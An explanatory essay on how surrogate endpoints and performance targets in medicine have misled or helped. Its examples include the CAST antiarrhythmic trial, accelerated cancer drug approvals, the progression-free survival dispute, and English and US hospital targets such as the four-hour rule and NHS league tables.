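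In June 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75% (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded to it on the surrogate endpoint, suppression of extra beats.

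In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
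|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% among patients who took a drug and 3.5% among those who took a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. The investigators continued to compare moricizine with placebo until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths.

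Ordinary practice would probably not have revealed the harm. Heart attack survivors often die anyway, so a doctor with 20 such patients had little reason to blame the drug for one more death. Non-fatal rhythm disturbances, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either. In a later analysis of the CAST data, patients whose beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of an arrhythmia than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who compared these patients without a placebo group could easily have concluded that suppression was saving lives.

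CAST is a real case of the surrogate paradox, and the investigators could not explain the deaths. Maloney suggests that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, particularly when part of the heart is short of blood. He also notes that beta-blockers lengthened the lives of patients with extra beats, apparently not by suppressing the beats. Judging drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could therefore have led doctors to undervalue an effective treatment, as well as to use two harmful ones.

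*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the CAST result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial did not study. Some treat the episode as proof that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms, but the philosopher of science Bennett Holman thinks the drug companies' financial interests distorted the case too much for it to settle that question.

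### Torcetrapib, ACCORD and bevacizumab

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise it. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took a statin, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, the drug had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" kind, by 25%. The investigators stopped the trial in December 2006. By then, 93 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 of the others, and heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events were 25% more common with the drug.

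Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone, so the harm it did may have had nothing to do with cholesterol. Later drugs of the same type lacked those effects. Two of them, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, raised HDL but did not reduce heart attacks. A third, anacetrapib, reduced them modestly, by about as much as its effect on "bad" cholesterol would predict. Toxicity may explain the deaths torcetrapib caused, but these results suggest that raising HDL in this way would not have helped patients much anyway.

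The ACCORD trial tested a target for HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, rather than a single drug. It enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in half of the patients (the intensive group) and between 7% and 7.9% in the others (the standard group), and reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, although the intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks.

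Within the intensive group, the risk of death was higher among patients whose blood sugar stayed high despite treatment, so the trial does not show that low blood sugar itself is deadly. Another large trial, ADVANCE, lowered HbA1c more gradually, to 6.5%, and found less kidney disease and no increase in deaths. HbA1c is a reasonable guide to damage to the small blood vessels of the kidneys and eyes, but a poor guide to survival when doctors lower it quickly with whatever combination of drugs works.

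Bevacizumab failed in a milder way. In a trial of 722 people with advanced breast cancer, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA approved this use in February 2008 on condition that further trials confirm the benefit. In those trials, progression-free survival improved by only about one to three months, and overall survival did not improve. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to show how approvals based on an unvalidated surrogate can mislead.

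The FDA withdrew the approval in 2011, citing risks that included severe high blood pressure and bleeding. Unlike encainide and flecainide, bevacizumab showed no sign of shortening lives overall, but the gain in the surrogate had shrunk and the FDA no longer thought it worth the side effects. European regulators kept the approval for use with paclitaxel on much the same evidence, so the decision depended on more than the data.

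### Surrogates that held up

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is one of the most successful surrogates in medicine. In a trial of 1,156 patients published in 1997, half took two antiviral drugs and half took the same two plus a third, indinavir. Adding indinavir suppressed the virus much more strongly. Over the following months, 11% of the patients on two drugs developed AIDS or died, against 6% of those on three. Other trials found that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with less illness. The FDA came to accept lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval, so companies no longer had to wait for patients to fall ill or die.

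An earlier HIV marker, the count of the CD4 immune cells that the virus destroys, was a less reliable surrogate for survival. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms were assigned to take zidovudine either immediately or only when they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but three-year survival was 92%, compared with 94% for those who waited. A higher CD4 count is a good sign in an individual patient, but the small rise caused by the drug did not improve survival.

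Blood pressure has even more evidence behind it. A 2016 meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, prevented about 27% of strokes and 13% of deaths from any cause. The trials included several unrelated kinds of drug, so the benefit is unlikely to come from an effect of one of them other than lowering blood pressure.

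Blood pressure alone cannot show which drug is better. In the ALLHAT trial, patients on doxazosin developed heart failure at about twice the rate of patients on an older diuretic, although blood pressure was fairly similar in the two groups. The investigators stopped the doxazosin arm early.

One difference between the successes and the failures is how close the marker is to the cause of the disease. HIV causes AIDS by multiplying, so a drug that stops it multiplying acts on the disease itself. Extra heartbeats may be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and HDL a sign of a healthy metabolism. This difference is easier to see in hindsight, because in 1985 the case for suppressing extra beats sounded about as convincing as the case for lowering blood pressure. A more reliable difference is that researchers had tested whether blood pressure drugs prevented strokes and deaths, and whether HIV drugs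 prevented AIDS and deaths. In both cases, drugs that worked in different ways had helped patients. Researchers had no comparable evidence about how the rhythm drugs affected deaths until CAST.

### What happens after accelerated approval

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. According to Fortune (2024), the program was meant to speed access to HIV drugs, but 85% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs.

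*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined the 46 cancer drug indications that received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2013 to 2017. An indication is a particular use of a drug, so one drug approved for two cancers counted twice. By the time of the study, 20 indications (43%) had shown a benefit in overall survival or quality of life, 19 had not, and 7 still had no results after a median of 6.3 years.

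The programme exists to take chances on promising drugs, so some will fail. A success rate of about half among the drugs with results might be acceptable if the FDA removed the failures quickly. However, it had converted 29 of the 46 indications to regular approval and withdrawn only 10. Since only 20 had shown a benefit, at least 9 became regular approvals without evidence that patients lived longer or felt better.

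The confirmatory trials often relied on surrogates too. Of the 48 indications that the FDA had converted to regular approval by 2023, 19 were supported by overall survival, 21 by progression-free survival and 7 by tumour shrinkage. The FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval was for a different use from the original one, often an earlier stage of treatment, which left some questions about the original patients unanswered. Cliff also warns, in the American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, that the FDA loses much of its leverage over a company once it grants regular approval.

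Counting indications also does not show how much the successful drugs achieve. *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* (ecancer, 2025) reports on a *BMJ Medicine* study of 178,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, who received cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Fewer than half of the drugs later proved to lengthen life, and a small number accounted for most of the years of life gained. Waiting for survival data on every drug would have spared many patients an ineffective treatment, but it would also have delayed the few drugs that provided most of the benefit.

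### How the evidence for cancer drugs has changed

*Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 US approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025, not only accelerated ones. The proportion based on overall survival fell by more than half, while the proportion based on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, rose more than fourfold. The approximate numbers in brackets are calculated from totals of about 30 approvals in the first five years and 155 in the last five, which are consistent with the percentages.

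| Main endpoint | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% (12) | 18.7% (29) |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% (11) | 32.9% (51) |
| Response rate | 10% (3) | 42.6% (66) |

The number of approvals based on overall survival therefore more than doubled, even though their share fell. The FDA still approves drugs that lengthen life, but it has added a much larger number whose effect on survival was unknown when they reached the market.

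Response rate became a more common endpoint partly because more approvals relied on trials without a comparison group. The share of approvals based on such trials grew from 12.9% to 37.2% over the same period. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so researchers can credit a drug with shrinking them even if every patient took it. They can't tell from such a trial whether the drug prolonged survival, because they don't know how long the patients would have lived without it.

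Shkabari and colleagues object more to the lack of any follow-up than to surrogates themselves. Most of the recent surrogate-based approvals were regular approvals, which, unlike accelerated approvals, do not require a confirmatory trial. This objection is serious, but it is stronger for some drugs than for others. Good evidence supports some surrogates, such as disease-free survival in early HER2-positive breast cancer. Also, 60% of the 385 approvals were for new uses of existing drugs, some of which had already lengthened life in another cancer or at another stage.

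Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, reviewed 60 approvals that the FDA granted for these drugs between January 2006 and January 2025. The approvals were based on 67 trials, 28 of which had a surrogate as their main endpoint. Seven of these 28 showed a statistically significant gain in overall survival and five showed an improvement in quality of life, while 17 showed neither. But 12 of the 67 trials had no comparison group and so could not have shown a survival gain. The 17 therefore include both trials of drugs that failed to help and trials of drugs that nobody had properly tested.

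One of the failures was nivolumab for liver cancer. It received accelerated approval after shrinking tumours in 14.3% of patients, but did not outperform the existing drug in a randomised trial. The manufacturer withdrew this use in July 2021, yet an influential set of American treatment guidelines recommended it until October 2022.

Even in the trials that measured overall survival as a main endpoint, the median gain was 2.1 months, and only 12 of the 39 reported better quality of life. Judging a drug only by survival can also be an example of the McNamara fallacy.

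### The dispute over progression-free survival

Oncologists have argued about progression-free survival more than any other surrogate. Trials usually count a cancer as having progressed when the diameters of the tumours on a scan have grown by 20%. Booth and Eisenhauer argued in 2012 that delaying this growth has value only if patients live longer or feel better as a result. They said that if progression-free survival were a good surrogate for overall survival, a drug should have a similar hazard ratio for both. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event with the new drug divided by the rate without it, so 0.5 means half the rate.

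Defenders of progression-free survival often reply that later treatments hide a drug's effect on survival, particularly if patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows. Booth and Eisenhauer responded by citing paclitaxel, which lengthened the lives of women with ovarian cancer even though some in the control group received it later.

They also pointed out that death is a definite event, while progression depends on when patients have scans and who reads them. Patients who drop out can add further bias. In the trials of everolimus for neuroendocrine tumours that Jamal and colleagues discuss, the drug improved progression-free survival but not overall survival. The analysis stopped counting 35% of the patients on everolimus before their cancer had progressed, compared with 20% of the control group. If the patients who left because of side effects were also the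 sickest, those who remained would make the drug look better than it was.

*Before We Throw out Progression-Free Survival As a Valid End Point…*, a letter in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, defends the endpoint against criticism by Booth and Eisenhauer. Its main objection is that the hazard ratios for progression-free and overall survival should not be expected to match, because a drug that patients stop taking at progression may do nothing for them afterwards. The letter also corrects Booth and Eisenhauer's claim that a tumour whose diameter grows by 20% grows by 44% in volume. The correct figure is 73%, because 1.2³ is about 1.73, but this does not affect their argument.

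Suppose a drug increases the median time to progression from 3 months to 6, and patients in both groups then live for another 12 months. The letter compares the medians:

- Progression: 3 / 6 gives a hazard ratio of 0.5.
- Death: (3 + 12) / (6 + 12) = 15 / 18 gives a hazard ratio of about 0.83.

Patients gain three months either way, but the gain in survival is much harder to detect. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the standard formula is:

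events needed = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

Here HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.5 requires about 65 events, while detecting one of 0.83 requires about 945 deaths. A trial with 300 deaths would detect that survival gain only about 35% of the time. Many cancer trials are about this size, so failing to find longer survival is often weak evidence that there is none.

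The example also depends on survival after progression varying between patients, which the letter only hints at when it notes how variable survival is. If every patient lived exactly 12 months after progression, patients would die in the same order as their cancers had progressed, and once all of them had died, the drug's effect would be as clear in survival as it had been in progression. The effect becomes hard to see because some patients live for two months after progression and others for three years.

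The letter shows that a trial can miss a real gain in survival, but not that any particular trial has done so. The example assumes that both groups live equally long after progression. If the drug's side effects, or a more resistant cancer, reduced this to 9 months in the treated group, median survival would be 15 months in both groups, with no gain for patients. Progression-free survival would be the same in either case, and a trial with 300 deaths would be too small to distinguish the two cases reliably. The defence therefore supports running larger trials, combining several or following patients for longer, but it does not justify assuming that the drug works.

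Some patients may value a delay in progression even if it doesn't extend their lives, since it can mean fewer symptoms and less worry. But Jamal and colleagues cite a review of trials in which a drug improved progression-free survival without improving overall survival, and only 20.5% of those trials reported better overall quality of life.

Whether progression predicts survival also depends on the cancer and the treatment. Belin and colleagues found 91 studies of the question, 47 of which concluded that progression-free survival was a valid surrogate. Only 24 of the 47 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, the review's minimum, and 15 gave no adequate numerical support.

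The review also describes a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict any effect on survival. Recent lung cancer trials show why the size of the effect matters. Osimertinib after surgery reduced the rate of recurrence or death by about 73% in patients with an EGFR mutation, and The Cancer Letter's *Tagrisso increased OS in early-stage EGFR-mutated lung cancer* (2026) reports that patients given the drug were still living longer after eight years. In extensive-stage small-cell lung cancer, adding tarlatamab to durvalumab more than tripled progression-free survival and lengthened median survival by more than eight months, according to The Cancer Letter's *Tarlatamab + durvalumab extend median OS for patients with ES-SCLC* (2026). Pembrolizumab after surgery had a much smaller effect. Kret (2026), in *Adjuvant Pembrolizumab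 Sustains DFS Benefit in Resected NSCLC*, reports a median disease-free survival of 58.7 months, against 43.3 with placebo, and a hazard ratio of 0.85. After about seven years, the hazard ratio for death was 0.98, which is practically no difference.

### Current US guidance on overall survival

The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), recommends overall survival as the main endpoint where feasible, especially for cancers that kill quickly. The FDA accepts that waiting for survival results may be impractical for slow-growing cancers or those with very effective treatments, and companies may then use another main endpoint. But it wants every randomised cancer trial to collect enough survival data to check whether the drug is shortening lives. It notes that several drugs have shrunk tumours or delayed their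 growth but had toxicity that outweighed the benefit.

To carry out this check, a company would decide in advance how large an increase in the death rate it needs to rule out, and justify the choice. It would keep following patients who stop taking the drug or move to another treatment, and include their deaths in the main analysis. The FDA would also restrict planned switching from the control group to the new drug, allowing it mostly in diseases with few or no other treatments. This would make survival results clearer but disadvantage patients in the control group, who might otherwise have received the drug when their cancer grew.

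Ruling out harm is a much lower standard than showing a benefit. In the pembrolizumab trial, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio for death ran from 0.81 to 1.18. If the company had set out to rule out a 20% increase in the death rate, a hazard ratio of 1.2, the drug would have passed, although there was no evidence that it lengthened life. When the draft appeared, Bishal Gyawali, a cancer researcher at Queen's University in Canada, welcomed its emphasis on survival but asked whether the FDA wanted proof that patients live longer or only reassurance that they do not die sooner (comments reproduced in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*).

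Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival*, reports that other commenters wanted the FDA to ask for less, and sought more freedom in choosing endpoints and closer agreement with international guidelines. The mid-2026 version of FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still lists the guidance as a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. The guidance also focuses on randomised trials, so its check for harm would not cover trials without a comparison group, which supported more than a third of cancer drug approvals from 2021 to 2025.

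## Studies of hospitals and doctors judged by targets

Governments seldom test hospital targets in controlled trials, because they usually impose a target on every hospital at once. Most of the evidence therefore comes from natural experiments, in which researchers compare the people or places a policy affected with those it did not, or with what earlier trends would have predicted. Some of these studies found harm, but one found that a crude and often gamed target saved lives.

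### Hospital mortality ratios

The hospital mortality ratio that O'Mahony attacked compares the number of patients who died with the number who would have died at national rates:

ratio = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

Statisticians use national records to estimate each patient's risk of dying, based on factors such as age, diagnosis and other illnesses, then add up the risks to get the expected number of deaths. A ratio of 110 means 10% more deaths than expected. England has used two versions of the ratio. The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) counts deaths in hospital, and the summary hospital-level mortality indicator (SHMI) also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge.

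A hospital's expected deaths depend on what clerks code from the notes. Suppose 143 of a hospital's 1,000 pneumonia patients die. Nationally, 25% of pneumonia patients with a serious second illness on their record die, compared with 10% of the others.

| | Second illness on record | No second illness on record | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 patients | 800 patients | 130 | 143 | 110 |
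| After more thorough coding | 300 patients | 700 patients | 145 | 143 | 99 |

The hospital goes from worse than average to slightly better than average without treating anyone differently. The second figure may well be more accurate, but comparisons between hospitals will partly reflect how thorough their coders are. They may also reflect whether a hospice is nearby, since patients with nowhere else to go die in hospital.

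In 2013 the Keogh review used the two ratios to select 14 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run one or more NHS hospitals, for investigation. It also called for a study of whether the ratios track avoidable deaths. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), experienced doctors reviewed the notes of 100 randomly chosen deaths from each of 34 trusts with high, low and middling ratios. They judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) more likely than not to have been avoidable. On average, a trust with an HSMR 10 points higher had a share of deaths judged avoidable only 0.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). The SHMI result was similar.

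This link is weak. If avoidable deaths alone explained why one hospital had a ratio of 115 and another 105, the avoidable share of deaths would be about 8 percentage points higher in the first hospital. The reviewers often disagreed (their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which could have hidden part of the association. But even if it hid half, nearly all of the variation in the ratios would still come from something else.

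Avoidable deaths are too few to move the ratio much. A hospital with 1,500 expected deaths a year might have 54 avoidable ones. If carelessness doubled that number, the hospital's ratio would rise from 100 to 103.6, which is within the range of year-to-year variation due to chance.

Ranking hospitals directly on avoidable deaths, as the UK government planned to do by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year, doesn't help either. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, judged the plan unsuitable on statistical grounds. England then had 141 acute trusts, so 2,000 reviews would come to about 14 per trust. If 3.6% of the deaths were avoidable, the reviews would find about one avoidable death for every two trusts. Hogan and colleagues suggest using case reviews to learn how to improve care, and reserving mortality ratios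 for conditions that kill many patients and have good clinical data.

### The four-hour emergency target

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a figure the government later lowered to 95%. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some hospitals met the target by drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations during the weeks when officials measured performance, and by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours would not begin.

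*Incentivizing performance in health care*, which sorts 48 side effects of performance schemes, classifies this as "gaming", the manipulation of behaviour to look better, as distinct from "misrepresentation", the manipulation of data. Bevan and Hood also found misrepresentation, in ambulance services that had "corrected" their response times to below a target of eight minutes.

According to Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare?* (2018), the four-hour target did not reduce overall mortality. In a paper that first appeared the same year, the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the patients whose waits the target had changed. Under the target, unusually many patients left the emergency department in the last minutes before four hours, and unusually few just afterwards. The economists used the pattern of shorter and longer waits to estimate how long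 the affected patients would otherwise have stayed and how many would have died. They estimated that the target shortened these patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by about 14%. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients, some perhaps only to meet the target.

This estimate assumes that waiting times and deaths would have followed a smooth pattern without the target. It also leaves out any harm to patients waiting in ambulances outside the hospital. Still, a hospital cannot easily fake a death rate, and the study is better evidence about deaths than a list of ways hospitals gamed the target. Bevan and Hood showed that this gaming happened, but the target may still have done more good than harm.

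### Paying family doctors by points

In 2004, the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, one of the largest performance-pay schemes in medicine. Family practices earned points on nearly 150 indicators, such as the proportion of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was below a set level. Payments for these points could make up about a quarter of a practice's income.

Tim Doran and colleagues (2011) followed care in 148 English practices, covering 23 activities that earned points and 19 that did not. Care that earned points improved faster than earlier trends predicted, at least initially. Care that earned no points kept to its earlier trend in the first year but was significantly below it by the third. This is the "tunnel vision" of the typology, in which people attend to what is measured and overlook the rest. The multitask model of incentives also predicts this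 result.

Cut-offs can also distort care within a single measure. *Care that Matters* (Saver, Martin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a doctor who works to lower a healthy patient's systolic blood pressure from 141 to 139, which counts as a success under a threshold of 140. Lowering a heart attack survivor's pressure from 180 to 155 would not count, although it would do far more good.

The scheme had little or no effect on deaths. Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared the UK with a weighted combination of other rich countries that had no such scheme. They estimated 3.7 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people from the illnesses the scheme covered, with a confidence interval from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. A reduction of 3.7 would be worthwhile across a whole country, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

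In 2014 the NHS in England stopped paying practices for 12 of the indicators in its pay-for-performance scheme. Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018) compared these with six indicators that stayed in the scheme, using records from 2,819 practices. Scores on all 12 fell in the first year, while scores on the other six hardly changed. The recorded rate of lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, and the rate of thyroid testing for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.

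Laboratory results enter the record automatically, but doctors have to type in that they gave advice. This difference suggests that much of the larger fall was in how often doctors recorded advice. Either doctors kept giving advice and stopped recording it, or some had been ticking the box without giving much advice. In both cases, the 62 points did not measure what patients received.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016. Daniel Morales and colleagues (2023) found that after three years Scottish practices had fallen behind English ones on 10 of 16 indicators, by about 40 percentage points for recorded mental health care plans and 14 for control of high blood pressure. The blood pressure result looks more like a loss to patients, but a patient with no recent reading counted as uncontrolled, so part of the difference may again be due to missing records.

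### Penalties for readmissions

In October 2012 the US Medicare programme began to cut payments to hospitals where too many patients were readmitted within 30 days. The penalties first covered heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. In *Quantity Over Quality*, Esposito, Selker and Salem (2015) doubt that hospitals control their readmission rates. They cite a Canadian study in which fewer than a fifth of urgent readmissions within six months were avoidable, and note that large teaching hospitals and those serving poor patients were the most likely to be penalised. In the typology, this problem is called "insensitivity".

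Between 2007 and 2015, the readmission rate fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for the penalised conditions and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. The drop was 1.5 points larger for the penalised conditions. At around the same time, however, Medicare began to accept more diagnoses on each claim, which made patients look sicker and so lowered risk-adjusted rates. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that this change accounted for about half of the apparent improvement.

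Researchers disagree about whether the penalties also caused deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) analysed about eight million hospital stays. Among patients with heart failure, the death rate in the 30 days after discharge was already rising before Congress passed the law, by 0.27 percentage points between two earlier periods. It then rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by 0.52 points after the penalties began. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, which is consistent with hospitals turning away people who needed a bed.

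However, the same study found no significant link between the programme and deaths within 45 days of admission. That period includes the hospital stay, so some patients who would have died in hospital may instead have died in the weeks after discharge, for example because more dying patients went home or to a hospice. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) used similar data and concluded that deaths after discharge had been rising steadily since before the programme and that the programme did not speed up the rise.

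The dispute is hard to settle because the penalties applied to nearly all general hospitals at once, leaving no similar hospitals for comparison. Each team instead had to compare the death rate with its own estimate of what the rate would have been without the penalties. A small change in that estimate can create or remove an effect of a quarter of a percentage point.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

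New York State began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery in 1990, first for hospitals and soon for individual surgeons. The state adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who doubted the adjustment had a reason to avoid risky cases.

Suppose a surgeon sees 200 patients. Of the 100 at high risk, 10% die with surgery and 20% without. Of the 100 at low risk, 2% die with surgery and 3% without. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 12 patients die and the published death rate is 6%. If the surgeon turns away the high-risk patients, the published rate falls to 2%, but 22 patients die.

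Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery among older patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. New Yorkers were no more likely than before to go out of state for the operation, as they might have done if local surgeons were refusing them. But in a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania, which also published surgeons' death rates, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for them.

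The economist David Dranove and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem by studying everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, and comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states. Bypass patients became healthier on average after publication, a sign of selection. Outcomes for heart attack patients overall became worse, particularly for sicker ones, and costs rose. In the two states, the sickest surgical patients became more likely to go to the most suitable hospitals, but not by enough to make up for the harm. Dranove and colleagues limited this conclusion to the short run. Their result and Peterson's can both be correct, because Peterson's covers only people who had the operation, while theirs also includes people who did not.

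### Quality measures that trials refuted

In two cases, doctors had to do something harmful to meet the measure. Esposito and colleagues describe how American quality bodies promoted beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for patients about to have surgery other than heart surgery. The main evidence was a trial published by Don Poldermans's team in 1999, which had only 112 patients and stopped early because the benefit seemed overwhelming.

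In 2008 the POISE trial assigned more than 8,000 patients to a beta-blocker or a placebo. Per 1,000 patients, the drug prevented about 15 heart attacks but caused about 8 deaths and 5 strokes. A hospital that counted only heart attacks would have judged the policy a success. Defenders of the policy objected that POISE used a high dose and started it just before the operation. But in 2012 Poldermans's university reported scientific misconduct in his trials, and a 2013 meta-analysis of the remaining trials also found more deaths among patients who started the drug before surgery. European guidelines did not advise against starting it before most operations until 2014.

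Intensive insulin treatment followed a similar course. High blood sugar is common in intensive care and is associated with a higher risk of death. In a 2001 trial in a surgical intensive care unit, keeping blood sugar strictly normal reduced deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. Strict control became an American quality measure for surgical patients, and other intensive care units also adopted it. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, included about 6,100 surgical and non-surgical patients. Within 90 days, 27.5% of those on intensive treatment had died, compared with 24.9% of those with a looser blood sugar target.

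These measures could harm patients even if nobody gamed them, and a hospital that complied fully would have done the most harm. A quality measure can also prolong a mistaken practice by paying doctors to continue it. Saver and colleagues point out that doctors are slow to change even without such payments. The typology lists this rigidity as "fossilization". Esposito and colleagues chose these examples to make a case, so the examples do not show how often quality measures are harmful.

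### NHS league tables since 2025

In September 2025 the NHS in England began ranking its trusts every quarter. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* lists 35 measures for acute trusts, which run general and specialist hospitals. According to Patient Safety Learning, the previous year's version had 23. Trusts near the top can gain more freedom to run themselves, while those near the bottom can face enforcement action and limits on senior managers' pay.

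Each scored measure gets a mark from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the average places a trust in one of four segments. Segment 1 is for averages below 1.94 and segment 4 for those above 2.77. A trust in financial deficit cannot do better than segment 3. The table ranks trusts by segment first and average second, so a trust with an average of 1.80 and a deficit ranks below one with an average of 2.30 and no deficit.

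The measures have equal weight, except that three infection rates count together as one. For a trust with 30 measures, going from the worst mark to the best on deaths improves its average by 0.1, as much as doing the same on helping inpatients to stop smoking. Few patients would choose that weighting, which resembles the arbitrary number Yankelovich warned about.

The framework also lists some measures that it does not score.

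| Scored for acute trusts | Listed but not scored |
|---|---|
| Emergency patients who leave within four hours | Patients cared for in corridors |
| Deaths, using the SHMI | Falls in hospital that cause harm |
| Readmissions within 30 days | Serious new pressure ulcers |
| Infections such as MRSA | Safety incidents that cause harm |

NHS England does not score some safety measures because, it explains, a high count may mean that staff report problems honestly, and scoring it would penalise them for doing so. American evidence supports this worry. *Beyond Measurement and Reward* (Berenson and Rice, 2015) describes how recorded cases of certain hospital errors, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery, fell by half in the three months after Medicare stopped paying for them. Surgeons are very unlikely to have become twice as careful so quickly, which suggests that hospitals were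 recording fewer of their errors. But leaving these harms unscored means that a trust's rank stays the same whether its patients fall often or rarely.

Patients had been lying on trolleys in English hospital corridors for years, but the NHS did not measure this nationally until May 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary sets plan for NHS to eradicate corridor care* (2026). In October, emergency departments recorded an average of 2,718 episodes of corridor care a day that lasted more than 45 minutes, and 19 trusts accounted for almost 43% of them. The number of cases will become a key measure of hospital performance in April 2027. If hospitals respond as they did to the four-hour target, they will move many patients out of corridors shortly before 45 minutes, and some of those patients may be better off as a result.

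Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) also notes that the tables cannot include many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival. The King's Fund objects that a single rank for each trust hides differences between its hospitals, of which Manchester's trust has ten. MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee want a 92% target for bed occupancy, with as much importance as the four-hour target. Each added measure would fill a gap but reduce the weight of the measures already in the average.

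The ranks are also imprecise. In an example from NHS England, a trust near the top could plausibly rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th, because it does very well on some measures and badly on others. The type of hospital also affects its rank. In the *Acute trust league table* online in June 2026, six of the eight trusts ranked from second to ninth were specialist hospitals, such as Moorfields for eyes and the Royal Marsden for cancer. They mostly treat planned patients and have no ordinary emergency department to lower their average. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) also found flaws in the design and, according to a summary by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, concludes that the tables need to be simpler and more consistent.

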